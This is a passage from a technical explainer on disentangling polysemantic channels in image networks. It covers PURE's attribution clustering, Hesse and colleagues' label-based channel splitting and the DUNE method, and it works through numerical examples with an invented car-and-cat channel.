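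O'Mahony and colleagues group the images in two stages. They first use agglomerative clustering to find the number of groups. It starts with every image in its own group and keeps merging the most similar groups until the next merger would exceed a set distance. K-means then sorts the images into that many groups, and the researchers remove outliers and any group with fewer than five images. The average of each remaining group, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector, which is a direction in the layer's activation space.

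Channel 35, for example, responds to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images show mainly a net-like pattern. A distance setting of 15 gives three groups, but the net group is too small to keep, so two concept vectors remain, based on only 52 of the 100 images. Any setting from about 16 to 28 gives two groups. The number of meanings therefore depends partly on the setting. O'Mahony and colleagues consider this useful because the user can choose how fine the concepts are. In channel 1, which responds to underwater scenes, a lower setting separates the scuba divers from the rest.

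Eight people, three of them domain experts, tested whether the concepts were coherent by looking for the intruder among images from one concept vector. The intruder came from another concept vector, often one for the same channel, so a typical task might be to spot a football pitch among apples. All eight people answered all four questions correctly. This is good evidence that the groups look different to people, but not much evidence of how the network produces them.

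A concept vector also describes the whole layer's response to apple images rather than a part of the channel, and any of the 2,048 channels can contribute to it. Two channels that both respond to apples would probably give similar vectors, even if they detect apples in different ways.

### From top images to virtual neurons

Dreyer and colleagues presented PURE at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. It also starts from a channel's top images, but it compares them by what happened one layer earlier. The procedure for one channel is:

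1. Run a dataset through the network and keep the 100 images on which the channel's peak activation is highest.
2. For each image, do a partial backward pass, which starts at the channel and stops at the layer before it. Gradient times activation then gives the attribution vector.
3. Choose a number of groups, k, and run k-means on the 100 vectors.
4. Treat the average of each group, its centroid, as one virtual neuron.
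5. For a new image, compute the attribution vector in the same way and assign the image to the nearest centroid.

No step needs class labels or training. A layer of 2,048 channels takes 204,800 partial backward passes, but each covers only one layer. Dreyer and colleagues say the method needs slightly more computation than clustering activations.

K-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until no vector changes group. Take four firings of the invented channel: the car and the cat from before, with vectors (2.0, 1.6, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1.8, 1.4, 0.5), and a dimmer version of each with every entry at three quarters. Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are badly placed, with A on the bright car and B on the dimmer car. The distances are:

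| Firing | To A, round 1 | To B, round 1 | To A, round 2 | To B, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright car | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 2.34 |
| Dimmer car | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| Bright cat | 3.43 | 2.98 | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Dimmer cat | 3.08 | 2.57 | 3.08 | 0.75 |

In round 1 the dimmer car and both cats go to B, which moves to their average, (0.5, 0.4, 1.05, 0.82, 0.42). The dimmer car is now closer to A, so it changes group, which leaves the cars in one group and the cats in the other. Further rounds change nothing. K-means doesn't always recover from a bad start, so people often run it several times and keep the tightest grouping.

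### Both at once, or neither

If every top image were as bright as the two from the table of contributions, the centroids would be the car vector and the cat vector themselves. Now suppose a new image shows a cat sitting on a car's bonnet, so that a single position of the preceding layer contains both. Its contributions are (2.0, 1.6, 1.8, 1.4, 0.5). The distance to the car centroid comes from the whisker and fur entries alone:

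√(1.8² + 1.4²) = 2.28

The distance to the cat centroid comes from the window and wheel entries:

√(2.0² + 1.6²) = 2.56

PURE therefore assigns the image to the car group, and the description omits the cat. The image is closer to the car group because the cat's contributions, which that group lacks, are slightly smaller than the car's. With the bias, the pre-activation is 6.8, about twice that of either object alone, so images with both objects would be at the top of the channel's list if the dataset contained any. If there were many of them and k were 3, they would probably form their own group, which could look like a third meaning.

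The nearest-centroid rule also assigns every image to car or cat, even if it fits neither. An image in which only the edge channel is active has the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), which is 2.56 from the car centroid and 2.28 from the cat centroid. If the channel fires on such an image, as it did for the boat whose signal came through the skip connection, PURE assigns it to cat. One could add a maximum distance beyond which an image gets no label, but Dreyer and colleagues don't describe one. A user also has to check that the channel fires at all, because when it doesn't, the attribution vector is all zeros and the nearest centroid is the one closest to the origin, which is again the cat centroid.

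### Measuring the groups with CLIP

A good split should group pictures that look alike and separate those that look different. Dreyer and colleagues measure this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and pictures that people would describe in similar words tend to have embeddings close together.

They first use LRP to crop each top image to the part that matters to the channel, which is the region where the pixels' relevance, slightly smoothed, exceeds 1% of its maximum. If eᵢ is the embedding of crop i, the distance between two crops is

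Dᵢⱼ = ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

The within-cluster distance is the average of Dᵢⱼ over all pairs of crops in the same cluster, and the between-cluster distance is the average over all pairs in different clusters. A large gap between the two means the clusters look clearly different.

For example, suppose the embeddings were single numbers, with two lipstick pictures at 0 and 1 and two boar pictures at 5 and 6. Grouping them by subject gives a within-cluster distance of 1 and a between-cluster distance of 5. Pairing the pictures at 0 and 5, and those at 1 and 6, would put one lipstick and one boar in each group, with a within-cluster distance of 5 and a between-cluster distance of 3.

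Dreyer and colleagues first use the measure to look for polysemantic channels, by running k-means with k = 2 on the CLIP embeddings. In ResNet-50's penultimate layer, this made the pictures in each group more alike for most of the 2,048 channels, and clearly more alike for a few hundred. The smaller gains on the other channels are weak evidence of polysemanticity, because k-means forms groups with small internal distances and so produces a gap even where there is no natural division. For example, if a hundred evenly spaced points on a line are cut in the middle, the average distance is 17 spacings within a cluster and 50 between clusters. The few hundred channels stand out because their gains are larger, but there is no sharp boundary between polysemantic channels and the rest.

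O'Mahony and colleagues had reported that most of the channels they analysed in Inception V3 showed some polysemanticity. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the networks differ and showing some polysemanticity is a much weaker criterion than gaining clearly from splitting.

### PURE against activations and DINOv2

Dreyer and colleagues also used the measure to compare methods. For each channel in the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, they divided the same 100 images in three ways: by attribution vectors, by the activations of the channel's own layer (following O'Mahony and colleagues), and by the vision transformer DINOv2's embeddings of the crops. They then computed the CLIP distances for each grouping.

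On ResNet-101 with k = 2, the attribution clusters separated the pictures better than the activation clusters did, and almost as well as the DINOv2 clusters. The attribution clusters also did better than the activation clusters on the other two networks and for k = 3, 4 and 5, so the advantage is unlikely to be an accident of one network or one choice of k. But the three networks have the same basic design and classify the same dataset, and all the tests use the penultimate layer. The activation baseline is also simpler than the original method, which chooses the number of groups for each channel and discards outliers.

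Activation clustering can fail when many of a channel's top images come from one ImageNet class. Those images share many features unrelated to the channel, so they form one tight cluster and everything else ends up in the other. Dreyer and colleagues show this for channel 143 of ResNet-50, where the class is custard apple, and channel 385, where it is shoji, a Japanese paper screen. On channel 1147, almost every top image comes from a different class, so no two have similar activations and the clusters are mostly noise. Clustering by attributions is less prone to such errors, but both methods give misleading clusters on channels 614 and 1055.

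A high score on the CLIP measure shows that a method has sorted the pictures well, but not that it has found separate causes. DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues include as an ideal visual separation, scores best although its embeddings come from outside the ResNet. It is good at telling pictures of lipstick from pictures of boars, whatever made the channel fire. PURE's result is still informative because nothing in its clustering step favours groups that look coherent. If the upstream causes were unrelated to the visible content, the clusters would be visual mixtures and would score badly. The measure can also penalise a correct grouping. For example, channel 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes in both dog ears and toy windmills, but CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills.

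The correlation test, in which attribution distances matched CLIP distances better than activation distances did, doesn't use clustering, so that advantage doesn't depend on k-means or the choice of k. Dreyer and colleagues compared all pairs among the top 50 images of every channel in the layer, which comes to 1,225 pairs per channel and about 2.5 million for ResNet-50. They estimated the error by dividing the distances into 30 subsets. This probably underestimates the error slightly, because pairs in different subsets can share an image.

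### Two meanings or three

PURE succeeds most clearly on channels whose two groups have nothing visible in common. With k = 2, it splits ResNet-50's channel 1381 into printed letters and orcas, and channel 915 into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Dreyer and colleagues also show channels 1929 and 1506 as effective splits. Some of their example meanings are unrelated, such as lipstick and boars, while others are more closely related, such as white spots on dark round objects and on bird wings. White spots could count as a single meaning, so a clean split into two groups doesn't by itself show that a channel is polysemantic.

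These examples were chosen, so the five channels that Dreyer and colleagues drew at random are a useful complement. They judge two monosemantic (162 and 1804) and three polysemantic (141, 310 and 1657). PURE separates the images of 310 and 1657 well, but channel 141 appears to have three meanings, so two clusters don't fit it. Three out of five is more than one would expect if only a few hundred of the 2,048 channels were polysemantic. The difference could be due to the very small sample, but people looking at pictures may also identify two meanings more readily than the CLIP measure does.

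Channel 1177 has the same problem as channel 141. Its top images are far apart in CLIP's space, which suggests a mixture, but splitting them into two clusters hardly reduces the distances. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the channel having three meanings. If three well-separated causes account for similar numbers of top images, k-means with k = 2 has to merge two of them, and merging the two with the closest attribution vectors gives the tightest clusters. The resulting virtual neuron is still polysemantic, but its label would not show this.

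Raising k for every channel would create other errors. As k rises from 2 to 5, the within-cluster distance generally falls, but the between-cluster distance often falls too. For example, splitting the lipstick pictures at 0 and 1 into two groups lowers the between-cluster distance from 5 to 4.2, because the short distance between two lipsticks now counts as a between-cluster distance. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most channels are rather monosemantic. But the lipstick example has two meanings and shows the same fall from k = 2 to k = 3, so the trend is better evidence that most channels have few meanings than that they have only one.

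The obvious alternative is to choose k separately for each channel. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, do this for CLIP embeddings of a ResNet-50 channel's top 50 patches. They try k from 2 to 5 and keep the value with the highest silhouette score. For each patch, the score compares a, the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

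s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average score over the four lipstick and boar pictures is 0.80 with two groups. It drops to 0.39 when the two lipsticks are in separate groups, because a cluster of one scores 0 by convention. The higher score therefore correctly indicates two groups. One could choose k for attribution vectors the same way.

The silhouette score can't be computed for a single group, so it can't directly show that a channel should be left whole. Gupta and Kumar try to address this by comparing the score with scores for randomly rotated copies of the embeddings. Rotation doesn't change the distances between embeddings, so the copies get the same score as the original, apart from differences caused by the random starts of k-means. The comparison therefore can't show whether the embeddings form separate clusters or a single group.

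### The limits of a label

A virtual neuron is a label for a group of attribution vectors. PURE doesn't change the network, so it can't reduce the network's accuracy. Someone checking a decision can use PURE to see whether a firing looks like a car firing or a cat firing. But several things one can do with a real channel are difficult or impossible with a virtual neuron.

The image with the cat on the bonnet gets only one label, although both causes contribute to the firing. Reporting both distances (2.28 and 2.56) instead of just the smaller one would not show that both objects are present, because the image with only edges gives the same two distances in the opposite order.

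Feature visualisation by optimisation doesn't work in the usual way either. It requires a number that changes gradually as pixels change, but the label stays at "cat" until the attribution vector crosses the boundary between the centroids, then jumps to "car". Hesse and colleagues call visualisation in this situation "non-trivial or even impossible". "Non-trivial" seems more accurate, because one could optimise an image for a high activation of the channel while penalising the distance to one centroid. The picture would then depend partly on the penalty's strength.

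Bağcı and colleagues also class concept vectors as virtual, and say that feature visualisation can't be applied directly to either method's results. But O'Mahony and colleagues visualised their concept vectors, because a direction in a layer is a weighted sum of channels, which optimisation can handle. The picture for channel 35 was not interpretable. The picture for the apple direction showed round shapes with the hollow around a stem, and the one for the sports direction showed large green areas like playing fields. These pictures show what activates a combination of many channels, which may differ from what channel 35 contributes to it.

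Splitting the labels also doesn't split the weights that lead to the next layer. If the invented channel has a positive weight to a lorry detector, both car firings and cat firings still pass through that weight. A virtual neuron has no outgoing weights of its own, so a single weight still contains many connections.

For the same reason, nobody can switch off a virtual neuron. Setting the channel to zero whenever PURE assigns an image to cat would remove everything the channel detected in that image. It would also do nothing for the image with the cat on the bonnet, which PURE assigns to car. Removing only the cat from that image means subtracting the whisker and fur contributions, 1.8 and 1.4, from the pre-activation of 6.8, which leaves the car's 3.6. To do this for every image, the network would need separate channels for the two groups of incoming weights.

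## How can a channel be split inside the network with the help of class labels?

Hesse and colleagues replace a polysemantic channel inside the network with three new channels, one for each of its two meanings and one for a correction. The network then adds the three together to recover the original channel. The method uses the dataset's class labels twice, first to find polysemantic channels and then to decide which incoming weights belong to which meaning.

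### Finding the channels

Hesse and colleagues start by using gradient times activation to measure how much each channel in a layer contributes to the score of the correct class for each image. They divide each contribution by the layer's total to get the channel's relative attribution. A channel counts as relevant to a class if its relative attribution is above 0.03 in more than 75% of the class's training images. In a layer of 2,048 channels, an equal share would be about 0.0005, so the 0.03 threshold is roughly sixty times that.

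A channel that is relevant to two or more classes is a candidate for splitting. Many candidates will be detectors that related classes share, such as a fur detector that helps with several dog breeds. To separate these from polysemantic channels, Hesse and colleagues average the channel's attribution vectors over all training images of each class. If the channel detects the same thing in both classes, the two averages should be similar, because the same upstream channels made it fire. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold γ, set to 0.5, they say the channel has γ-polysemanticity for that pair of classes.

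If the car and the cat from the table of contributions are typical of their classes, the invented channel's average vectors for those classes have a similarity of 0.04, so the channel counts as polysemantic. A long-haired cat breed with a whisker activation of 1 and a fur activation of 3 has the vector (0, 0, 0.9, 2.1, 0.5). This vector has a similarity of 0.88 with the cat's, so the channel counts as having one meaning for those two classes.

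Comparing classes makes sense if superposition mostly combines things that rarely occur together, like the beak and car mirror in Hesse and colleagues' example. But the search can only find meanings that correspond to classes. It would miss two meanings that occur in images of the same class, or a second meaning that contributes 2% to the scores of thirty classes.

### Why 0.5?

Hesse and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, to help choose the threshold. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, and two classes have a high path similarity if few steps in the hierarchy separate them. For every pair of classes that share a relevant channel, they plotted path similarity against the cosine similarity of the average attribution vectors. Almost all the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 had a very low path similarity, so the threshold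 seldom selects a channel just because it is relevant to two closely related classes, such as two breeds of dog.

This is good evidence against one kind of mistake, but weaker evidence that the remaining channels really have two visual meanings, because WordNet doesn't record what things look like. Hesse and colleagues use it as a proxy for semantic similarity, which they use as a proxy for visual similarity. For the second step they cite *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (Deselaers and Ferrari, 2011), which tested experimentally whether the two are correlated. A correlation across many classes can still fail for a particular pair. The dog ears and toy windmills of channel 271, for example, are far apart in WordNet despite their shared triangles. If a channel detected those triangles through different upstream channels in the two cases, it would fall below the threshold, and the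 WordNet distance would appear to confirm that its meanings are unrelated.

### Three copies of a channel

To split a channel, Hesse and colleagues insert a new layer between the preceding layer and the channel's own. The new layer contains an unchanged copy of every other channel in the original layer, and three copies of the channel to be split. All three start with the original's incoming weights. The method then removes some of the connections, or edges, from each copy:

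- The first copy loses the edges that belong to concept 2.
- The second copy loses the edges that belong to concept 1.
- The third copy, the residual, loses both groups and keeps only the shared edges.

The first two copies feed into the original channel with a weight of 1, and the residual feeds in with a weight of −1. Both of the first two copies keep the shared edges, so subtracting the residual prevents those edges from counting twice.

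An edge from upstream channel i belongs to concept 2 if

ρ × r₂ᵢ > r₁ᵢ

where r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are its entries in the average attribution vectors of the two classes, and the margin ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, a positive r₂ᵢ has to be more than twice as large as r₁ᵢ. The rule for concept 1 is the same with the classes swapped. An edge that meets neither condition is shared.

To prove that the copies add up to the original, it is enough to follow a single weight w through each case:

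| Term | First copy | Second copy | Residual | First + second − residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge of concept 1 | w | 0 | 0 | w |
| Edge of concept 2 | 0 | w | 0 | w |
| Shared edge | w | w | w | w |
| Bias | b | b | b | b |

Adding the copies together restores every original weight and the original bias. The combined pre-activation therefore equals the original channel's for any image, including images of other classes, provided that the network adds the copies before it applies the ReLU. The proof holds even if the method grouped the edges badly, but it assumes that no edge belongs to both concepts.

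In the invented channel, the window and wheel connections belong to the car, and the whisker and fur connections belong to the cat. The edge detector contributes 0.5 to both, so they share its connection. Each copy of the channel has the full bias of −0.5.

| Image | Car copy | Cat copy | Residual | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cat | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Cat on a car's bonnet | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0 | 6.8 |

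The last row is the image to which PURE could give only one label. Here both copies respond, each as strongly as it would to its own object alone. One can also now switch off the cat. Removing the cat copy leaves the car copy minus the residual, which lacks the shared edges and the bias. These cancel each other in this example, but in general one must also remove the residual to keep the full car copy.

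As with PURE, the outgoing weights stay mixed, because the three copies merge again before the next layer.

### Setting the margin

Hesse and colleagues choose ρ automatically for each split. They try different values and measure the two copies on the training images of both classes. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the first and second copies' absolute activations over all positions in an image, the best ρ is the one that maximises

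(average of S₁/S₂ over images of class 1) + (average of S₂/S₁ over images of class 2)

So each copy should be active on its own class and close to zero on the other.

Suppose the edge detector contributes 0.8 in car images and 0.6 in cat images, while everything else about the invented channel stays the same. The connection is then shared if ρ is between 0 and 0.75, and belongs to the car if ρ is higher.

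| | Connection shared | Connection given to the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car image: car copy, cat copy | 3.9, 0.3 | 3.9, −0.5 |
| Ratio | 13 | 7.8 |
| Cat image: cat copy, car copy | 3.3, 0.1 | 2.7, 0.1 |
| Ratio | 33 | 27 |
| Score | 46 | 34.8 |

The lower ρ is better. Removing the connection leaves the cat copy's bias unbalanced, and an activation of −0.5 on a car counts as a failure to stay near zero, just as +0.5 would.

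The score is an average of ratios, so it is sensitive to small denominators. If the car copy's activation on the cat image were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the ratio would rise from 33 to 66, although the split would hardly be better. In the original example, the inactive copies are exactly 0, so the score isn't finite. This is probably less of a problem in a real network, where S₁ and S₂ add up absolute values from many positions and are unlikely to be close to zero by chance.

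### Digital clocks and cauliflowers

The main example in Hesse and colleagues is channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Its average attribution vectors for the two classes have a similarity of 0.47, only just below the threshold. The upstream channels that the two classes use overlap considerably, so this is a fairly hard case by the method's standard.

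They split the channel using ImageNet's training images and tested it on the validation images. For each class, they plotted the distribution of activations in the original channel and in the two new ones. On digital clocks, the first new channel's distribution closely follows the original's, while the second channel is mostly inactive. On cauliflowers, it is the other way round. Each plot uses a small sample, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, but the separation is clear.

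Because the new channels are real channels, one can also visualise them by optimisation. Hesse and colleagues use MACO, a method from 2023. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), MACO optimises the phases and keeps the magnitudes constant, so that the result stays close to natural images. The optimiser can't change the strength of the high frequencies, so it can't produce the high-frequency noise that spoils unconstrained visualisations.

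The MACO image for the original channel contains both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. The two are more isolated in the images for the new channels, though some cauliflower is still faintly visible in the clock channel. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this remaining cauliflower comes from edges that the two new channels still share. With a similarity of 0.47, one would expect a fair number of shared edges.

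The visualisations are arguably better evidence than the activation plots, because the method chose edges to produce the separation seen in the plots. It removed from each copy the edges that matter mainly to the other class, and it set ρ to keep each copy's activation low on that class. The validation images do show that the separation carries over to new clocks and cauliflowers. But MACO used no information about either class, and it still produced mostly clocks for one channel and mostly cauliflower for the other.

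The plots still give some information, since the same procedure wouldn't separate just any two classes. In the earlier example of the cat and the long-haired breed, setting ρ to 1 sends the whisker edge to the first copy and the fur edge to the second. On an image of the ordinary cat, the copies give 1.8 and 1.4, which are 56% and 44% of the original's 3.2. A clean separation therefore requires two classes with different upstream causes. However, Hesse and colleagues had already selected for this by requiring a low cosine similarity.

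### All the detected channels

Hesse and colleagues repeated the measurement for every channel in the layer that met the criterion. They divided the new channels' activations by the original's, and left out images in which the channel's relative attribution was below 0.03, since the concept is probably missing from those. The averages are:

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
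| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

On average, each new channel responds strongly to its own concept and is slightly negative on the other, so the split works. But the paper doesn't report how many channels these averages cover or how much the channels differ. An average over five channels would be much weaker evidence than one over five hundred, and an average of −21% could include some splits that failed.

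The values above 100% and below 0% arise from how the rule for edges treats inhibition. Suppose the invented channel has a sixth input, from a detector of road markings, which contributes −0.4 in car images and 0 in cat images. Since ρ × 0 is greater than −0.4, the rule assigns this edge to the cat copy and removes it from the car copy. On a car image the original channel now gives 3.2, but the car copy still gives 3.6, or 112.5%, and the cat copy gives −0.4, or −12.5%. The first row of the results shows a very similar pattern. Hesse and colleagues write that the first new channel "almost exactly mimics" the original, but at 114% it seems to be missing some inhibition that the original had.

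### Why 105 and not 100?

In the road-marking example, 112.5 and −12.5 add up to 100. If the three copies add up to the original, the first plus the second minus the residual must be 100% for each image, and therefore for the average over any set of images. The reported averages instead give 114 − 9 − 0 = 105 for concept 1 and −21 + 125 − 0 = 104 for concept 2.

Several simple explanations don't work. Rounding three numbers to whole percentages can account for at most 1.5 points. If the original's activation came from after the ReLU and the copies' from before it, the totals would be below 100, because the ReLU can only increase the denominator. The paper's text mistakenly reverses its table, assigning the −9% to the first new channel on concept 2 and the −21% to the second on concept 1, but that reading gives totals of 93 and 116, which are further from 100.

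A more likely cause is that some edges belong to both concepts. This is impossible with positive entries, since r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ can't each be larger than the other. It happens easily with negative entries, because multiplying a negative number by ρ makes it larger. Suppose the sixth input contributes −0.2 in both car and cat images, and ρ is 0.5. Then ρ × (−0.2) = −0.1, which is greater than −0.2, so the edge counts as belonging to the cat and, by the same calculation, to the car. All three copies therefore lose it. The original channel gives 3.4 for the car and 3.0 for the cat, but the copies add up to 3.6 and 3.2, or 106% and 107% of the original values.

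This explains why both totals are too high, since only inhibition goes missing, but it fits the residual less well. Under the published rule, the residual keeps only edges that are excitatory in both classes or have no effect in either. Edges that excite the channel about equally in both classes would then have to add up to almost nothing, while edges that inhibit it about equally add up to 5%. A negative bias could produce this by cancelling the shared excitation, as it does in the invented channel, but the paper gives no biases. The released code may also treat negative entries differently from the published inequality. Counting the edges missing from all three copies would settle the question.

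If the explanation is right, the modified network is not quite identical to the original, although Hesse and colleagues claim it is. They don't report the network's accuracy before and after the change, and an error of 5% in a few of 2,048 channels might not affect it noticeably. A simple fix is to treat edges that meet both conditions as shared, which restores the proof. Bağcı and colleagues, who include Hesse, compare absolute values in the corresponding rule of their later method, which also prevents the problem.

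### More than two meanings

The method splits a channel for one pair of classes at a time. Suppose the invented channel also fires for sailing boats, through a sail detector that contributes 3.0. This detector is inactive in car and cat images, so its average entry is 0 for both classes, and the rule treats its edge as shared and keeps it in all three copies. On a boat with the usual edge contribution, the car copy, the cat copy and the residual each give 3.0, and these combine correctly to 3.0. But both supposedly disentangled channels now respond to boats as strongly as the original did.

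The reported averages would not show this, because they cover only images of the two classes. The image patches shown for channel 1660 would not show it either, because Hesse and colleagues chose them to represent the two classes equally. The residual's average of 0% also covers only images of the two classes. Hesse and colleagues conclude from it that the residual carries very little information and may not need an explanation, but on the boat image the residual carries the whole signal. Bağcı and colleagues list the "uninterpretable residual" among the method's drawbacks.

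Hesse and colleagues expect that applying the method repeatedly could handle more meanings, though they don't test this. For the invented channel, one would split the car copy into car and boat, and the cat copy into cat and boat. Each split adds its own residual, and the first residual remains, which makes seven channels. Two of them detect boats, and another subtracts boats again. The total would still be correct, but seven channels would be a strange way to describe one channel with three meanings.

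### Labels, layers and thresholds

The need for class labels limits which layers the method can work in. In the penultimate layer, many channels probably respond to things typical of a few classes, so the average over a class is a reasonable stand-in for a concept. A curve detector in an early layer contributes a little to hundreds of classes and may not meet the 3% criterion for relevance to any of them. Hesse and colleagues tested only the last convolutional layer, partly for simplicity and partly because they suspected the more meaningful concepts in later layers would be easier to separate.

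Even in that layer, a class label determines which images to average but doesn't identify what the channel detects in them. The clock channel might respond to glowing digits, to dark rectangular frames, or to both through different upstream channels. In the last case, averaging over the class would merge the two causes into one vector, and the new channel would still be polysemantic.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the thresholds of 0.03, 75% and 0.5 by hand. They argue that the right values depend on whether a user would rather miss some polysemantic channels or include some that aren't polysemantic. That is fair, but the reported averages also depend on these thresholds. A higher γ would admit pairs of classes with more similar causes, such as the two kinds of cat, and the new channels would probably separate those classes less well.

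## How can a channel be split into any number of parts without labels?

Bağcı and colleagues' method, DUNE (called ELUDe in an earlier version of their paper), combines weight-splitting with PURE's clustering to avoid the label-based method's restriction to pairs of classes. It groups a channel's firings by their causes and then builds one new channel, a subunit, for each group. DUNE requires only a collection of unlabelled images, but a meaning that never appears in them can't form a group.

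### Sorting the firings

DUNE starts by collecting the positions at which a channel is most active. Most of the experiments use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. A token takes the place of a position, and one entry of its vector takes the place of a channel. ("Unit" covers both.)

In the main experiment, Bağcı and colleagues sample two tokens from each ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million in total, and keep the 400,000 (about 16%) on which the unit is most active. PURE keeps 100 images. A larger selection can include a meaning that is too weak to reach the top 100, but it also mixes firings of very different strengths, so it is more important to scale every contribution vector to length 1. After scaling, the invented channel's car vector is (0.77, 0.61, 0, 0, 0.19) and its cat vector is (0, 0, 0.77, 0.60, 0.21).

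A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for regions where many vectors lie close together. Roughly speaking, it links all vectors that are closer than a certain distance and gradually lowers that distance, so that large groups break up into smaller ones. The user sets a minimum size, and pieces smaller than this count as noise. (The full algorithm also increases the distances around isolated vectors, so that a few strays can't hold two dense groups together.)

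Suppose the dataset contains thousands of images of cars, thousands of cats, and a handful of cats on car bonnets, and that all images of one kind give the same vector. The scaled car and cat vectors are 1.39 apart. The bonnet vector lies between them, 0.70 from the car and 0.81 from the cat. Once the linking distance falls below 0.81, the cats separate from the rest, and below 0.70 the bonnet images separate from the cars. The bonnet images are too few to form a cluster, so they become noise, whereas PURE would have labelled them as cars. If there were enough of them, they would form a third cluster, as they could in PURE.

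DUNE uses the smallest clusters that this process produces. It averages the vectors in each cluster, giving less weight to those with a low probability of membership, and scales the average to length 1. The scaled average is the cluster's representative.

Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can also find no division, and DUNE then leaves the unit whole. In one run on a layer of DINOv2, 95 of the 768 units were left whole. HDBSCAN therefore gives a way to handle channels with only one meaning, which the silhouette score could not.

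But the number of parts depends on the user's settings. With 60,000 positions per unit and a minimum cluster size of 1,000, that DINOv2 layer has about 4 subunits per unit on average. With 400,000 positions it has 8, and lowering the minimum size to 750 raises this to 11.4. Bağcı and colleagues adjust these settings so that DUNE produces about as many features as the methods they compare it with. The average number of subunits is therefore largely the user's choice, and the data determine how the subunits are distributed, with some units getting one and others eight or more. This is useful, but the number of subunits is far from a reliable count of a unit's meanings.

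### Dividing the weights

DUNE next decides which subunits should receive each incoming weight. Let rⱼᶜ be the entry for upstream channel j in the representative of cluster c. A set S of clusters wins channel j if

ρ × (smallest |rⱼᶜ| in S) > (largest |rⱼᶜ| outside S)

The margin ρ lies between 0 and 1, so every cluster in the winning set must clearly exceed every cluster outside it. The weight Wⱼ then goes in equal parts to the winning clusters. If no set wins, all K clusters share it equally:

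- Wⱼ / |S| for each cluster in the winning set, and 0 for the others;
- Wⱼ / K for every cluster if there is no winning set.

If three clusters have entries of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, the first two win together, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is greater than 0.1. The first can't win alone, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 is less than 0.5. In this way, a fur detector could serve a cat subunit and a dog subunit but not a car subunit.

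The rule is less clear if the entries fall off in several steps. With entries of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 and the same margin, the first cluster wins alone, but the first two also win as a pair. The earlier version of the paper requires exactly one winning set, so, read literally, it would split the weight equally among all three clusters, although the first accounts for most of the contribution.

The bias needs dividing too. DUNE works out what fraction of each upstream weight a subunit has received, averages these fractions over all upstream channels, and gives the subunit that fraction of the bias. For the invented channel, the fractions for the car subunit are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5. The complete split is:

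| | Original channel | Car subunit | Cat subunit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window weight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wheel weight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whisker weight | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fur weight | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Edge weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Value on the car image | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Value on the cat image | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Value with a cat on the bonnet | 6.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

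The subunits share the edge weight as long as ρ is below 0.89. The edge detector contributes 0.5 in both images, but its entry after scaling is slightly larger for the cat because the cat's other contributions are smaller. With ρ at 0.9, the cat subunit would get the whole edge weight.

DUNE divides each weight and the bias among the subunits in fractions that add up to 1, so the subunits sum to the original pre-activation for any image. It needs no residual channel because each subunit receives only part of a shared weight instead of a full copy. As before, the network must add the subunits before applying any nonlinearity.

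DUNE also makes it easier to split channels with more than two meanings. If the invented channel also fires for sailing boats, with a sail contribution of 3.0, repeated two-way splits produce seven channels. DUNE produces three if the boats form a cluster. It assigns the sail weight to the boat subunit and divides the edge weight among all three. On a boat with the usual edge contribution, the boat subunit gives 3.06 and the other two give −0.03 each, for a total of 3.0. These values differ slightly from 3.0 and 0 because DUNE divides the edge weight and the bias in different proportions.

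If there are too few boats to form a cluster, the sail detector's entry is 0 in both the car and the cat representatives. Because the entries tie, each subunit gets half of the sail detector's weight, and both output 1.5 on a boat. As with the label-based method, the total is correct, but the car and cat subunits both respond to boats.

DUNE chooses ρ separately for each unit. It tries twenty values from 0.05 to 1 and keeps the one at which each subunit stands out most from the others on the firings in its own cluster.

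### Measuring coherence

The main competitors are sparse autoencoders, which learn to approximate a whole layer at once, so their features don't belong to particular units.

Bağcı and colleagues use three main measures of whether a unit has a single meaning:

- The C-Score takes the 100 images on which a unit is most active. For each image, it looks up the original layer's activation vector at the position where the unit peaks. The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors, multiplied by 100, with stronger firings counting for more.
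- SIM@1 tests how well a single concept predicts the strength of a unit's activity across new images.
- In the judge ranking, three vision-language models compare two units at a time. Each unit appears as a grid of its nine most activating images, and the models choose the more coherent grid. They see every pair twice with the grids swapped, in case they favour one side, and the majority decides.

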